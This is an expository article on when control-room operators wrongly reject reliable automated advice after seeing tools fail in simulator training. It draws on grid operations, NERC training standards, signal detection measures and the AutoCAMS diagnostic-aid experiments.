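# When training makes operators distrust and ignore reliable automation

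## Control room operators, automated advice and simulator training

People who run power grids, direct air traffic or screen baggage use software that warns them of problems and often suggests how to respond. The software is sometimes wrong, and operators who follow it without checking can cause an accident. Trainers therefore stage software failures in a simulator to teach trainees to check. But a trainee who has watched a tool fail several times in an afternoon may go back to work and reject, ignore or delay acting on advice that is nearly always right. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this disuse.

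This section is about the control room of an electricity transmission grid. Most of the experiments were done in other settings, mainly simulated process plants, air traffic control and airport baggage screening, so how far they apply to the grid is always partly a matter of judgement.

### The work and the tools

A transmission system operator is the company or public body that runs a high-voltage grid. From here on, "operator" alone means a person who works in its control room. Operators keep generation matched to demand, which holds the grid's frequency steady, and keep voltages and line currents within their limits. They tell power stations to produce more or less, switch lines out for repair and back in again, and respond when lightning or a failed transformer puts equipment out of service.

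In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports on a 2026 conference panel where Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, divided the operator's job into making sense of alarms and forecasts, deciding, and acting. Singhvi also said that operators now have more data and scenarios to weigh, often with less experience of novel conditions.

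Automated tools give operators advice at each of these steps. Here, "advisory" means an automated alert, diagnosis or recommendation that the operator is free to reject.

Contingency analysis produces many of the alerts that grid operators receive. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from a model of the grid's current state, calculates the resulting flows and voltages, then restores that element and repeats the process with the next. If losing line A would push line B past its limit, an alert appears, and the operator can change generation or switching while both lines are still in service. These studies run around the clock. TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, has moved its own to a platform that is at least ten times faster, according to DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). Because contingency alerts concern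 a loss that has not happened and usually will not happen that day, the operator seldom finds out whether they were right.

Alarm processing deals with events that have already happened. One fault can set off dozens of signals as breakers open, voltages dip and protective relays operate, and a faulty sensor may "chatter", switching the same alarm on and off. An alarm processor groups and ranks the signals so that the operator sees a probable cause instead of a long list. Language models are starting to be used for this work. At a webinar in March, EPRI (2026) showed an early-stage demonstration of aLLarMa, an application that answers plain-English questions about alarms and has recently gained "basic suggested actions". In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presented another alarm tool, which runs its AI model on the utility's premises.

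Unlike an alert, a recommendation includes a remedy. TenneT's GridOptions proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect inside substations, which reroutes current. According to *GridOptions tool*, a paper on the system, the task covers a whole day of changing load and generation, and the operator must be able to get from each arrangement to the next. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. That label is loose if AI means machine learning, because the tool screens its options with fast, physics-based load-flow calculations, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). The same paper says the tool showed that even simple switching strategies could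 cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

Contingency analysis and alarm processing are standard equipment, but newer tools were at very different stages in 2025 and 2026. The California Independent System Operator has language-model agents in production to review planned outages, not for second-by-second control. As coordinator for much of the western United States, it receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day. According to Khuhro, the agents review the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies, while another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Human reviewers can see the evidence and make the final decisions. Khuhro's company built the system, so this account may overstate its benefits, but the claim that it is in use is fairly straightforward.

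The Swiss grid company Swissgrid (2026) has a tool called Optimizer that used to recommend which control energy to activate. Control energy is the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand. Between January and May 2025, staff brought into operation a version that activates the energy automatically. Operators have no recommendations to reject with a tool like this, so the remaining question is whether they leave it switched on.

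Elsewhere, adoption is more tentative. NESO, the British system operator, found tools for choosing switching arrangements partly developed and operational at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. NESO's own scheduling adviser, described in its *Volta*, was a development project with a proposed end date of February 2026. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents real-time recommendations as something machine learning can offer operators. At PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, ruled out autonomous operation and wrote that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

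The people who introduce these tools tend to measure uptake. A Swissgrid project manager says the common goal is a usage rate "as high as possible", and Khuhro calls adoption the milestone that matters. But uptake is a poor measure of good judgement, because an operator who accepts every advisory scores perfectly.

### Accuracy, trust and behaviour

An alerting tool can raise an alert or stay silent, and the condition it looks for can be present or absent, which gives four outcomes. For a contingency tool, the condition is that losing a certain line would overload another.

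| | The loss would cause an overload | The loss would cause no overload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tool raises an alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Tool stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

If the database holds last year's rating for a line that engineers have since upgraded, the tool compares the computed flow with a limit that is too low and raises a false alarm. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the computed flows are wrong, and the tool may give no alert for a real danger, which is a miss. Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms, which can make people respond more slowly or less often to true alarms (the "cry-wolf effect").

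A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed events. Two tools can both be right 99 per cent of the time while one errs only by false alarms and the other only by misses. An operator should double-check the first tool's alerts, but with the second should keep looking for problems when there is no alert. Someone at the 2026 panel asked how to test for missed events, and part of the answer was that a human in the loop provides a second line of defence. This works only if the human is looking when no alert has come.

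The four outcomes fit recommendations less well because a switching plan may work and still be worse than another plan. To call it wrong, one must compare it with what the operator would otherwise have done. GridOptions avoids the yes-or-no choice by presenting evidence for and against several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

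Accuracy is how often the tool is right in a given set of conditions, which an engineer can count from good logs. Trust is the person's attitude toward the tool, roughly the expectation that it will help, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. Behaviour is what the person does when an advisory comes or fails to come.

Operators' trust in a tool often does not match how they respond to it. An operator may think highly of the contingency tool and still respond late because they are on the phone with a power station. Another may distrust it and follow it anyway, because company procedure requires it or because there is no time to check. An experiment that finds lower trust ratings after a tool failure has therefore found a possible cause of disuse, but establishing disuse itself requires looking at what the participants did.

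Operators' responses to an automated tool include three distinct behaviours. Compliance means taking the action an alert calls for. Reliance, in the narrow sense used here, means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other. Cross-checking means looking at the underlying data before accepting or rejecting an advisory. It can look like reluctance to an observer, but it may be what the trainer wanted, unless it takes so long that the chance to act has gone.

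### Use, misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of Honeywell, defined the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it.

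Their definition of use fits an autopilot better than an advisory, because an operator accepts or rejects each advisory separately. In the control room, misuse means following or failing to check advice that should have been questioned. Disuse means rejecting advice, ignoring it or needlessly delaying action on it when using it would give a better result. AI researchers often call these "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". These terms imply a standard for what the operator should have done, so rejecting an advisory is not in itself a mistake.

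Parasuraman and Riley were cautious about predicting whether a person will rely on automation too much or too little. They wrote that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ a great deal. Two operators can therefore draw different conclusions from the same failure in training.

Trainers have mostly worried about misuse because it can cause visible accidents. In the 1990s, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Pilots have also kept trusting an autopilot until they crashed. The standard examples of disuse are less dramatic. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit, but no inquiry follows a loss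 like that. Similarly, a grid operator who carries out a bad switching recommendation can be held responsible for a visible error, while the cost of ignoring a good one may be hidden in the month's bill for managing congestion.

This lopsided concern is reasonable for advice about saving money, because a wrong switching action can spread trouble across a network, whereas ignoring good advice often costs only money. It is not reasonable for warnings, because an operator who dismisses a true contingency alert, believing that scepticism is the safe course, leaves the grid one fault away from an overload.

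### What simulator training must include

A training simulator reproduces the control room's displays but feeds them from a computer model of a grid instead of live measurements. An instructor can trip a line, disconnect a power station or black out a region, then stop and run the event again. Because the instructor knows the true state of the simulated grid, they can also use the simulator to teach trainees about their tools. They can corrupt a measurement, suppress an alarm or insert a bad recommendation and see how long the trainee takes to notice.

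The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, sets the rules for this training in North America. Its standard, *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2), took effect on 1 July 2016. The standard's ten-year review is now due, but NERC's August draft of the *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) defers it. NERC's stated reasons are an overhaul of its own procedures, more urgent projects and the absence of any known problem with the text.

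Under requirement R1, each company covered must take a "systematic approach" to training. This means listing the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, reviewing the list every calendar year, building training materials from it, delivering the training, and evaluating the programme annually. R2 applies the same duties to certain transmission line owners whose staff can operate the lines independently. Under R3, the company must verify at least once that each person can perform each assigned task, and must do so within six months when a task is new or changed.

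Requirement R4 obliges companies to give their operators emergency training with simulation technology if they control facilities with an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (a limit whose breach could set off cascading failures), or if they have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with a breach. In an article on training simulators, Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote R4 as the standard's call for simulation. R4 doesn't specify a number of hours. An earlier version set a minimum of 32 hours of emergency training, but the drafters removed it, reasoning that each company should determine the figure through its own analysis.

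PER-005-2 and its accompanying guidance and rationale do not address how often tools fail, in service or in training, or operators' trust in them. R4 requires technology that "replicates the operational behavior" of the bulk electric system (the grid). A simulator with an excellent grid model but no realistic advisory tools would seem to satisfy it.

The standard leaves a company free to fill the gap itself by adding "respond to a doubtful recommendation" to its task list. NERC's guidance suggests defining how promptly and accurately a person must perform a task, so the company could then count needless delay as a fault. Change may also come through NERC's standards work, since the August draft names AI tools among the subjects that will take up most of that work over the next three years.

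For now, each training department has to deal with the fact that a trainee may never see a reliable tool fail in the simulator. A trainee who spent the full 32 hours of the old rule in the simulator, with five advisories an hour, would receive 160 advisories. If a hypothetical tool is wrong once in 300 advisories, and errors occur independently and at the same rate as in service, the trainee has a (299/300)^160, or about 59 per cent, chance of finishing without seeing an error.

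In service, the tool is wrong about once in 300 advisories, which is too rare for instructors to rely on errors occurring naturally in training, so they stage them. A half-day session with 20 advisories, four of them wrong, gives every trainee some practice with errors. But that error rate is sixty times the rate in service, and a trainee who takes the session as a fair sample will return to work thinking the tool is wrong one time in five.

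## When rejecting automated advice is a mistake

A trainee may leave the simulator wrongly believing that the tool errs one time in five. That belief does no harm unless it changes how the trainee responds to alerts. The right response depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting, as well as on the tool's accuracy. If acting does little harm and an overload would be disastrous, the trainee should act on an alert that has a four in five chance of being true, and perhaps even on one with a one in twenty chance.

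### The cost threshold

Suppose a tool warns that a power line will overload within the hour unless the operator turns one power station down and another up (redispatch). Let p be the probability that the alert is true, given everything the operator knows. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a false alert, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a true one, minus what redispatch would have cost.

An operator who acts loses C_false if the alert is false, which comes to (1 − p) × C_false on average. An operator who ignores the alert loses p × C_miss on average. Acting is therefore better when

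p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should act on an alert when it is more likely true than not. The more harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, the lower the probability at which the operator should act.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a needless redispatch costs $20,000 and an ignored overload costs $2 million. The threshold is then 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1 per cent. Suppose also that only 5 in every 100 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 5 per cent. An operator who acts on all 100 wastes 95 × $20,000, or $1.9 million. An operator who ignores all 100 loses 5 × $2 million, or $10 million. Ignoring the tool is therefore disuse even though 19 in 20 of its alerts are false, and it costs an average of $81,000 per alert more than acting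 on it.

The same rule can justify a rejection. For a contingency alert, C_miss has to be weighted by the chance that the line is actually lost. If losing the line would cause $2 million of damage, but the chance of losing it in the hours concerned is one in a thousand, ignoring a true alert costs $2,000 on average and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. Operators rarely do this calculation at the desk, partly because a cascading blackout costs far more than $2 million and partly because security rules generally require them to guard against the loss of any single line, whatever the odds. But a trainer needs to do it at least roughly before marking a rejection as an error.

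### Checking before acting

Operators can often cross-check an alert. Suppose a check takes five minutes, uses $500 worth of the operator's attention and always gives the right answer. When there is plenty of time, checking is better than acting at once if the alert has less than a 97.5 per cent chance of being true, and better than ignoring the alert if that chance is above 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000. Checking first is then nearly always right, and trainers have no reason to discourage it.

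Checking is less worthwhile when the delay could make the remedy useless. Let d be the chance that the remedy no longer works by the time the check is finished. Checking then costs an average of $500 plus p × d × $2 million. If p, the chance that the alert is true, is 5 per cent, acting at once costs $19,000 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if d is below 18.5 per cent. TenneT's GridOptions covers up to the next 24 hours, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, which should usually leave time to examine its plans. There may not be time to check an alarm about a line that is already over its limit.

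### Hard cases

Rejecting an alert because of something the tool doesn't know isn't disuse, since p is the chance given everything the operator knows, but that knowledge has to bear on the alert in question. For example, a crew may have just taken a line out of service that the tool's model still shows in use. The outage pushes current onto the remaining lines, so the true overload may be worse than the one the tool calculated. An operator who ignores the alert because the model is out of date has found an error in the calculation but hasn't found out whether the line named in the alert is safe.

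Another operator never rejects an advisory, but keeps checking each correct one until it is too late to act. Each check looks diligent, and a log that lists only "accepted" or "rejected" would show a perfect record. This is still disuse, because the outcome for the grid is the same as if the operator had ignored the advice. To detect it, an assessor has to set a deadline for each advisory and count a late acceptance as a rejection.

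Disuse is harder to judge when the operator gets lucky. Suppose an alert has a 30 per cent chance of being true, the operator dismisses it without looking, and then the wind drops and the line never overloads. The decision was still disuse, because an operator who keeps deciding that way will lose heavily on average. Rejecting an alert for good reasons is not disuse, even if the operator is unlucky and the alert turns out to be true.

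Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define this idea formally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare a person with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The person under-relies on the AI if, when the two answers differ, they choose the AI's less often than the rational decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues also measure how much payoff this error loses, which is little when the two answers are about equally good.

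### How researchers count disuse

Experimenters usually can't see what a participant knew, so most of them count how often participants follow correct and wrong advice. They measure disuse as the share of correct advice that people reject, and misuse as the share of wrong advice that people accept. A report needs both figures because a person can do badly on one and well on the other.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that people making yes-or-no decisions improve on the AI's accuracy only if they reject wrong advice in more cases than they reject correct advice. Following the advice gives the same decision as the AI, so accuracy changes only when people reject it. Each rejection corrects an error if the advice was wrong and introduces one if it was correct.

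Overall agreement with a tool doesn't show whether people rejected correct or incorrect advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. Every decision is correct if they reject only the wrong advice, but only a third are correct if they accept all the wrong advice and reject half of the correct advice. The usage rates that grid companies quote have the same problem. Two operators who each reject one advisory in 300 have identical usage rates, even if one rejected the tool's only error and the other accepted it.

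Counting outcomes also needs a baseline, because people make mistakes even without automated advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the AI was right, the tutors who saw its verdict still answered wrongly 20.6 per cent of the time, against 13.4 per cent for the lay people. The tutors' error rate is not by itself a measure of disuse, because on the same kind of case without advice they were wrong 25.1 per cent of the time, and the lay people 22.3 per cent. The advice helped both groups, but the tutors benefited about half as much. They had little reason to discount it, since they were no more accurate than the lay people when working alone.

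Many researchers deal with the baseline problem by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them change their minds. They can then count only the cases where the advice contradicts the first answer. One measure is the share of cases where the person is wrong at first, the AI is right and the person switches. Another is the share where the person is right at first, the AI is wrong and the person keeps their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20 of them. The design suits GridOptions less well than it suits a diagnosis, because an operator may have no plan before the tool offers one. Thirteen of the reviewed experiments measured over-reliance as such, and only eight measured under-reliance.

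### Becoming stricter or becoming better

A person who starts to reject more bad advice may have become better at telling it from good advice, which psychologists call better discrimination. Or they may need less evidence than before to call any advice wrong. This shift in their response criterion makes them reject more good advice too.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

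d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these formulas to AI advice, and in their version a positive c means a leaning towards rejection and a negative c a leaning towards acceptance.

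Here is how a training course might look by these measures, with invented figures:

| | Before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct advice followed** | 95% | 80% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | 70% | 40% |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| **Leaning (c)** | −1.08 | −0.29 |

Suppose a trainer tests trainees only with bad advice, finds that they now reject 60 per cent of it instead of 30, and concludes that the course worked. The trainees are no better at telling good advice from bad; they just reject more of both. If the tool in service is wrong once in 300 advisories, they will now reject about 60 correct advisories in every 300 instead of 15, and accept only 0.3 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong advisory does at least 150 times as much harm, roughly, as rejecting a correct one.

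A shift in criterion isn't always bad. In Berger and colleagues' model, people who are about as accurate as the AI do best when they lean towards neither accepting nor rejecting its advice, while people who are less accurate do better if they lean towards accepting it. The model aims for the most correct decisions and treats both errors as equally serious. They aren't equally serious on the grid, so the best criterion there also depends on how much harm each error does.

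The clearest recent data on the distinction come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars but didn't work in the trade. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high, with advice from a "multi-modal" AI that combined the photographs with the technical details. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

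Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Because they rejected correct advice more often than wrong advice, they did worse than the AI alone. About 64 per cent of their decisions were correct, compared with the 75 per cent they would have reached by always following it.

Participants rejected 28 per cent of the correct advice and accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, which suggests that over-reliance was the bigger problem. But correct advice was three times as common, so rejecting it caused more wrong decisions than accepting wrong advice did. Guo and colleagues complain that the usual definitions of under-reliance and over-reliance lead to this sort of contradiction. The underlying problem was that participants could hardly tell good advice from bad.

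Mishra and colleagues also varied the display. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or both. From the plainest display to the fullest, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, while the share of wrong advice that they caught fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plain display and 0.38 for the full one, a tiny gain, while c moved from −0.31 to −0.56. People had mostly become more willing to agree. Since the AI was usually right, their accuracy still rose by five points, and someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the fuller display helped them judge. Participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI erred, and their flat fee gave them no financial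 reason to try.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also reports weak discrimination, as participants' alignment with the AI didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice. Participants could choose a treatment next to the one the AI had mentioned, and this partial agreement, which a yes-or-no count misses, helped preserve the quality of their decisions. Similarly, if a grid operator carries out most of a recommended redispatch, a log that records this as "rejected" will overstate disuse.

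### How often people reject correct advice

Four recent papers used the two-step design, or data that permit the same comparison, and got very different results. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten older datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on topics from skin cancer to fake videos. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after every case. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with two AI tools, one of which was biased towards dengue. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 expert players teamed up with AI agents and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt the agents' answers.

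The rates below cover only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right.

| | AI accuracy | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Berger and colleagues** | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| **Srinivasan and Thomason** | 71% | 68% at low trust, 40% otherwise | 26% at high trust, 8% at lower trust |
| **von Felten and colleagues, unbiased tool** | 50% | 45% | 42% |
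| **von Felten and colleagues, biased tool** | 50% | 88% | 25% |
| **Gor and colleagues** | 59% | 3.9% | 1.7% |

Berger and colleagues' figures are the strongest evidence that people reject too much advice, because they cover so many tasks. Correct advice contradicted the person's answer in 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong advice did in 13 per cent. People kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 14 per cent of all cases, and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in under 3 per cent. The researchers also calculated what would happen if a second person, who hadn't seen the advice, settled each disagreement. That person would side with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right, twice as often as people changed their own minds. But the second person would reject wrong advice in only 47 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for the first person. The second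 person would therefore accept more correct advice because they weren't attached to a first answer, not because they were better at spotting errors.

Unaided, the doctors got 74 per cent of cases right, slightly more than the AI, so keeping to a first diagnosis was often reasonable and the 40 per cent rate doesn't measure disuse alone. The rise to 68 per cent at low trust is harder to justify, because the AI displayed a confidence figure that matched its accuracy, which doctors could have used to pick out the better advice. Still, the comparison can't rule out that better diagnosticians trusted the AI less to begin with.

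Rejecting the biased tool's correct advice was often defensible. The researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, then gave them cases in which the tool kept diagnosing it. A participant who rejected a correct dengue diagnosis was wrong about the patient but had followed the information available. By Guo and colleagues' standard, some of that 88 per cent is warranted scepticism. The rest probably came from people who noticed the tool's bias and began to ignore its advice on the other diseases too.

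The quiz players show that disuse can be rare, even with AI agents much less reliable than a contingency tool should be. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one, and it then took an AI agent's answer 96 per cent of the time. But when a team had a wrong answer and one of its two AI agents agreed, the players rejected the other agent's correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

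None of these participants worked in a control room, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. The AI tools were also wrong in roughly a quarter to a half of cases, so the rejection rates don't apply to a tool that errs once in 300 advisories. The quiz result may apply better, because an operator with a mistaken diagnosis can often find a second display that seems to confirm it, particularly if both displays use the same faulty measurement.

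## What operators do after seeing an aid fail in training

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used a simulated control task to compare, or come close to comparing, people who had seen the tool fail in training with people who had not. The experiments in which people often rejected correct advice did not make this comparison. The Berlin psychologists worried mainly about misuse. They measured in detail whether failures make people check more and follow fewer wrong diagnoses, but paid much less attention to whether people also start to reject correct ones.

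### AutoCAMS and its diagnostic aid

The Berlin group used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings. The participant then has to find the cause and order the right repair. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected gas by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so checking a diagnosis competes with other work, as it would in a control room.

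When the aid in AutoCAMS detects a fault, it raises an alarm and names the cause. Some versions also list the actions to take, and the most automated version carries them out once the participant confirms the diagnosis. The closest equivalent on the grid is an alarm processor that also suggests a response.

AutoCAMS is good for studying cross-checking because it hides most of its readings. Participants have to click to see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of the last few minutes, and it disappears after ten seconds. The log therefore records which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. Most faults need two to four, and the hardest also need a couple of test interventions.

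In this set-up, disuse would mean vetoing a correct diagnosis, ordering a different repair, or checking for so long that the oxygen drifts out of range. The first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows roughly how much this would harm performance. A quarter of the 56 engineering students worked without the aid throughout. Their first repair order was right for about 91 per cent of faults, while students with the aid got close to 100 per cent right and were faster. Someone who ignored the aid completely would therefore start with the wrong repair about one time in eleven.

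The same experiment shows why the group worried about misuse. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Only one of the 14 students working without the aid misdiagnosed that fault.

### One false diagnosis at the start

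The second experiment tested whether seeing the aid fail once would change this. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and the 2012 paper has the full results. In the experiment, 88 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test before going on. They then practiced briefly with the most automated version of the aid, which made no errors, and heard the same warning.

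The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid diagnosed five faults correctly over half an hour and then gave a wrong diagnosis. For the other two, it made 20 correct diagnoses over two hours before the wrong one. One group in each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. All participants expected five half-hour blocks, so none could tell when the end was near.

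The early failure happened at work, not in training. It is a reasonable stand-in for a failure at the end of a course, but trainees might take a failure less seriously if they know an instructor arranged it.

Manzey and colleagues analysed trust and checking in the two groups that worked for two hours. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose further over the first three blocks. In the group that saw one early failure, trust fell sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level, despite many correct diagnoses.

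The students who had seen the early failure also checked more. They opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent in the other group. If a typical fault needs three readings, the first group would have skipped one or two of the 60 readings needed for 20 faults, and the second group about five. The difference is small because both groups checked nearly everything.

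This extra checking does not seem to have slowed the students down. The researchers timed each decision from the alarm until the student confirmed or vetoed the diagnosis, and found no significant difference between the groups. They don't give the average times, so a delay of a few seconds could have gone undetected, but long hesitation over every correct diagnosis would probably have shown up.

The final wrong diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20.4 per cent) and 2 of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent). This is the experiment's best-known result, but it is less clear-cut when broken down by group.

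| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No early failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **Early failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions, where the split was six to none. If the early failure had no effect, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 50, so the effect is probably real. The three-to-two split in the two-hour sessions is no evidence of an effect, yet those are the sessions in which the researchers found lower trust and more checking. The experiment therefore shows that an early failure makes people check more and that it protects them from a second failure soon afterwards, but it doesn't show that the extra checking causes the protection. The protection may also wear off after a run of correct diagnoses, though two errors are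 far too few to tell.

Another reason for caution is that operators can open a reading without taking it in. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow on their screens had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who judges checking by whether trainees open the right displays would have concluded that these five students had checked properly.

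### Did anyone reject correct diagnoses?

The 44 students who saw the early failure later judged a total of 550 correct diagnoses (22 × 5 plus 22 × 20). They could veto any of these, and the simulation logged their actions, but Manzey and colleagues do not report how many they vetoed. We therefore cannot calculate whether the students became better at telling good advice from bad or just harder to convince.

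The missing figure could matter a lot. Suppose that students without the early failure accepted 99 per cent of correct diagnoses. They accepted 20.4 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, of about 3.15. Students with the early failure accepted only 4.5 per cent of wrong diagnoses. If their d′ was also 3.15, they would have accepted about 93 per cent of correct ones. In other words, the whole fall in commission errors could have come from a shift in criterion, at a price of about 40 rejected correct diagnoses in 550 instead of five or six. (This treats each group as if it were one person, so it is only a rough guide.)

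I̶t is unlikely that so many vetoes occurred.

In the first experiment, students followed almost every correct diagnosis, but the aid had not yet failed at that point. More importantly, the readings in AutoCAMS show whether a diagnosis is correct. A student who doubts a correct diagnosis can check a few readings, find that they fit, and accept it within seconds.

Grid operators often have no such check, because a few live readings cannot confirm an overload that a contingency tool has only calculated. An operator who distrusts the alert may have to run another study or ask a colleague. If there is no time for either, the operator has to decide based on that distrust. So even if the Berlin students rejected hardly any correct diagnoses, operators whose tools are harder to check might still reject correct alerts.

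The experiment found that the students checked more carefully. It found no disuse, but it was a weak test for it. The drop in trust doesn't change this, because trust and behaviour did not change together. Trust fell sharply after the early failure without any measurable delay in responding, and the extra checking continued as trust recovered over the next two hours. The trust ratings alone would therefore not justify concluding that the students used the aid less at first or that they had returned to their old habits by the end.

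### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

An aid can also fail by staying silent about a fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people who had seen only such misses became warier of the aid's silence, its diagnoses or both. These misses occurred in training, unlike the early failure in the later experiment.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and detected all ten for the others. The experimenter gave the students who saw the failures feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the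 fourteenth.

The students who had seen the aid miss faults in training kept a closer watch while it was silent. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of them (about two in 11) failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80 per cent (about eight in ten) of the students who had only heard a warning. The groups were small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

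By the second miss, the gap between the groups had almost gone, at 18 and 22 per cent. One miss during the test had apparently taught the second group what the first group learned in training. The training helped the first group because they did not have to learn this from a real fault.

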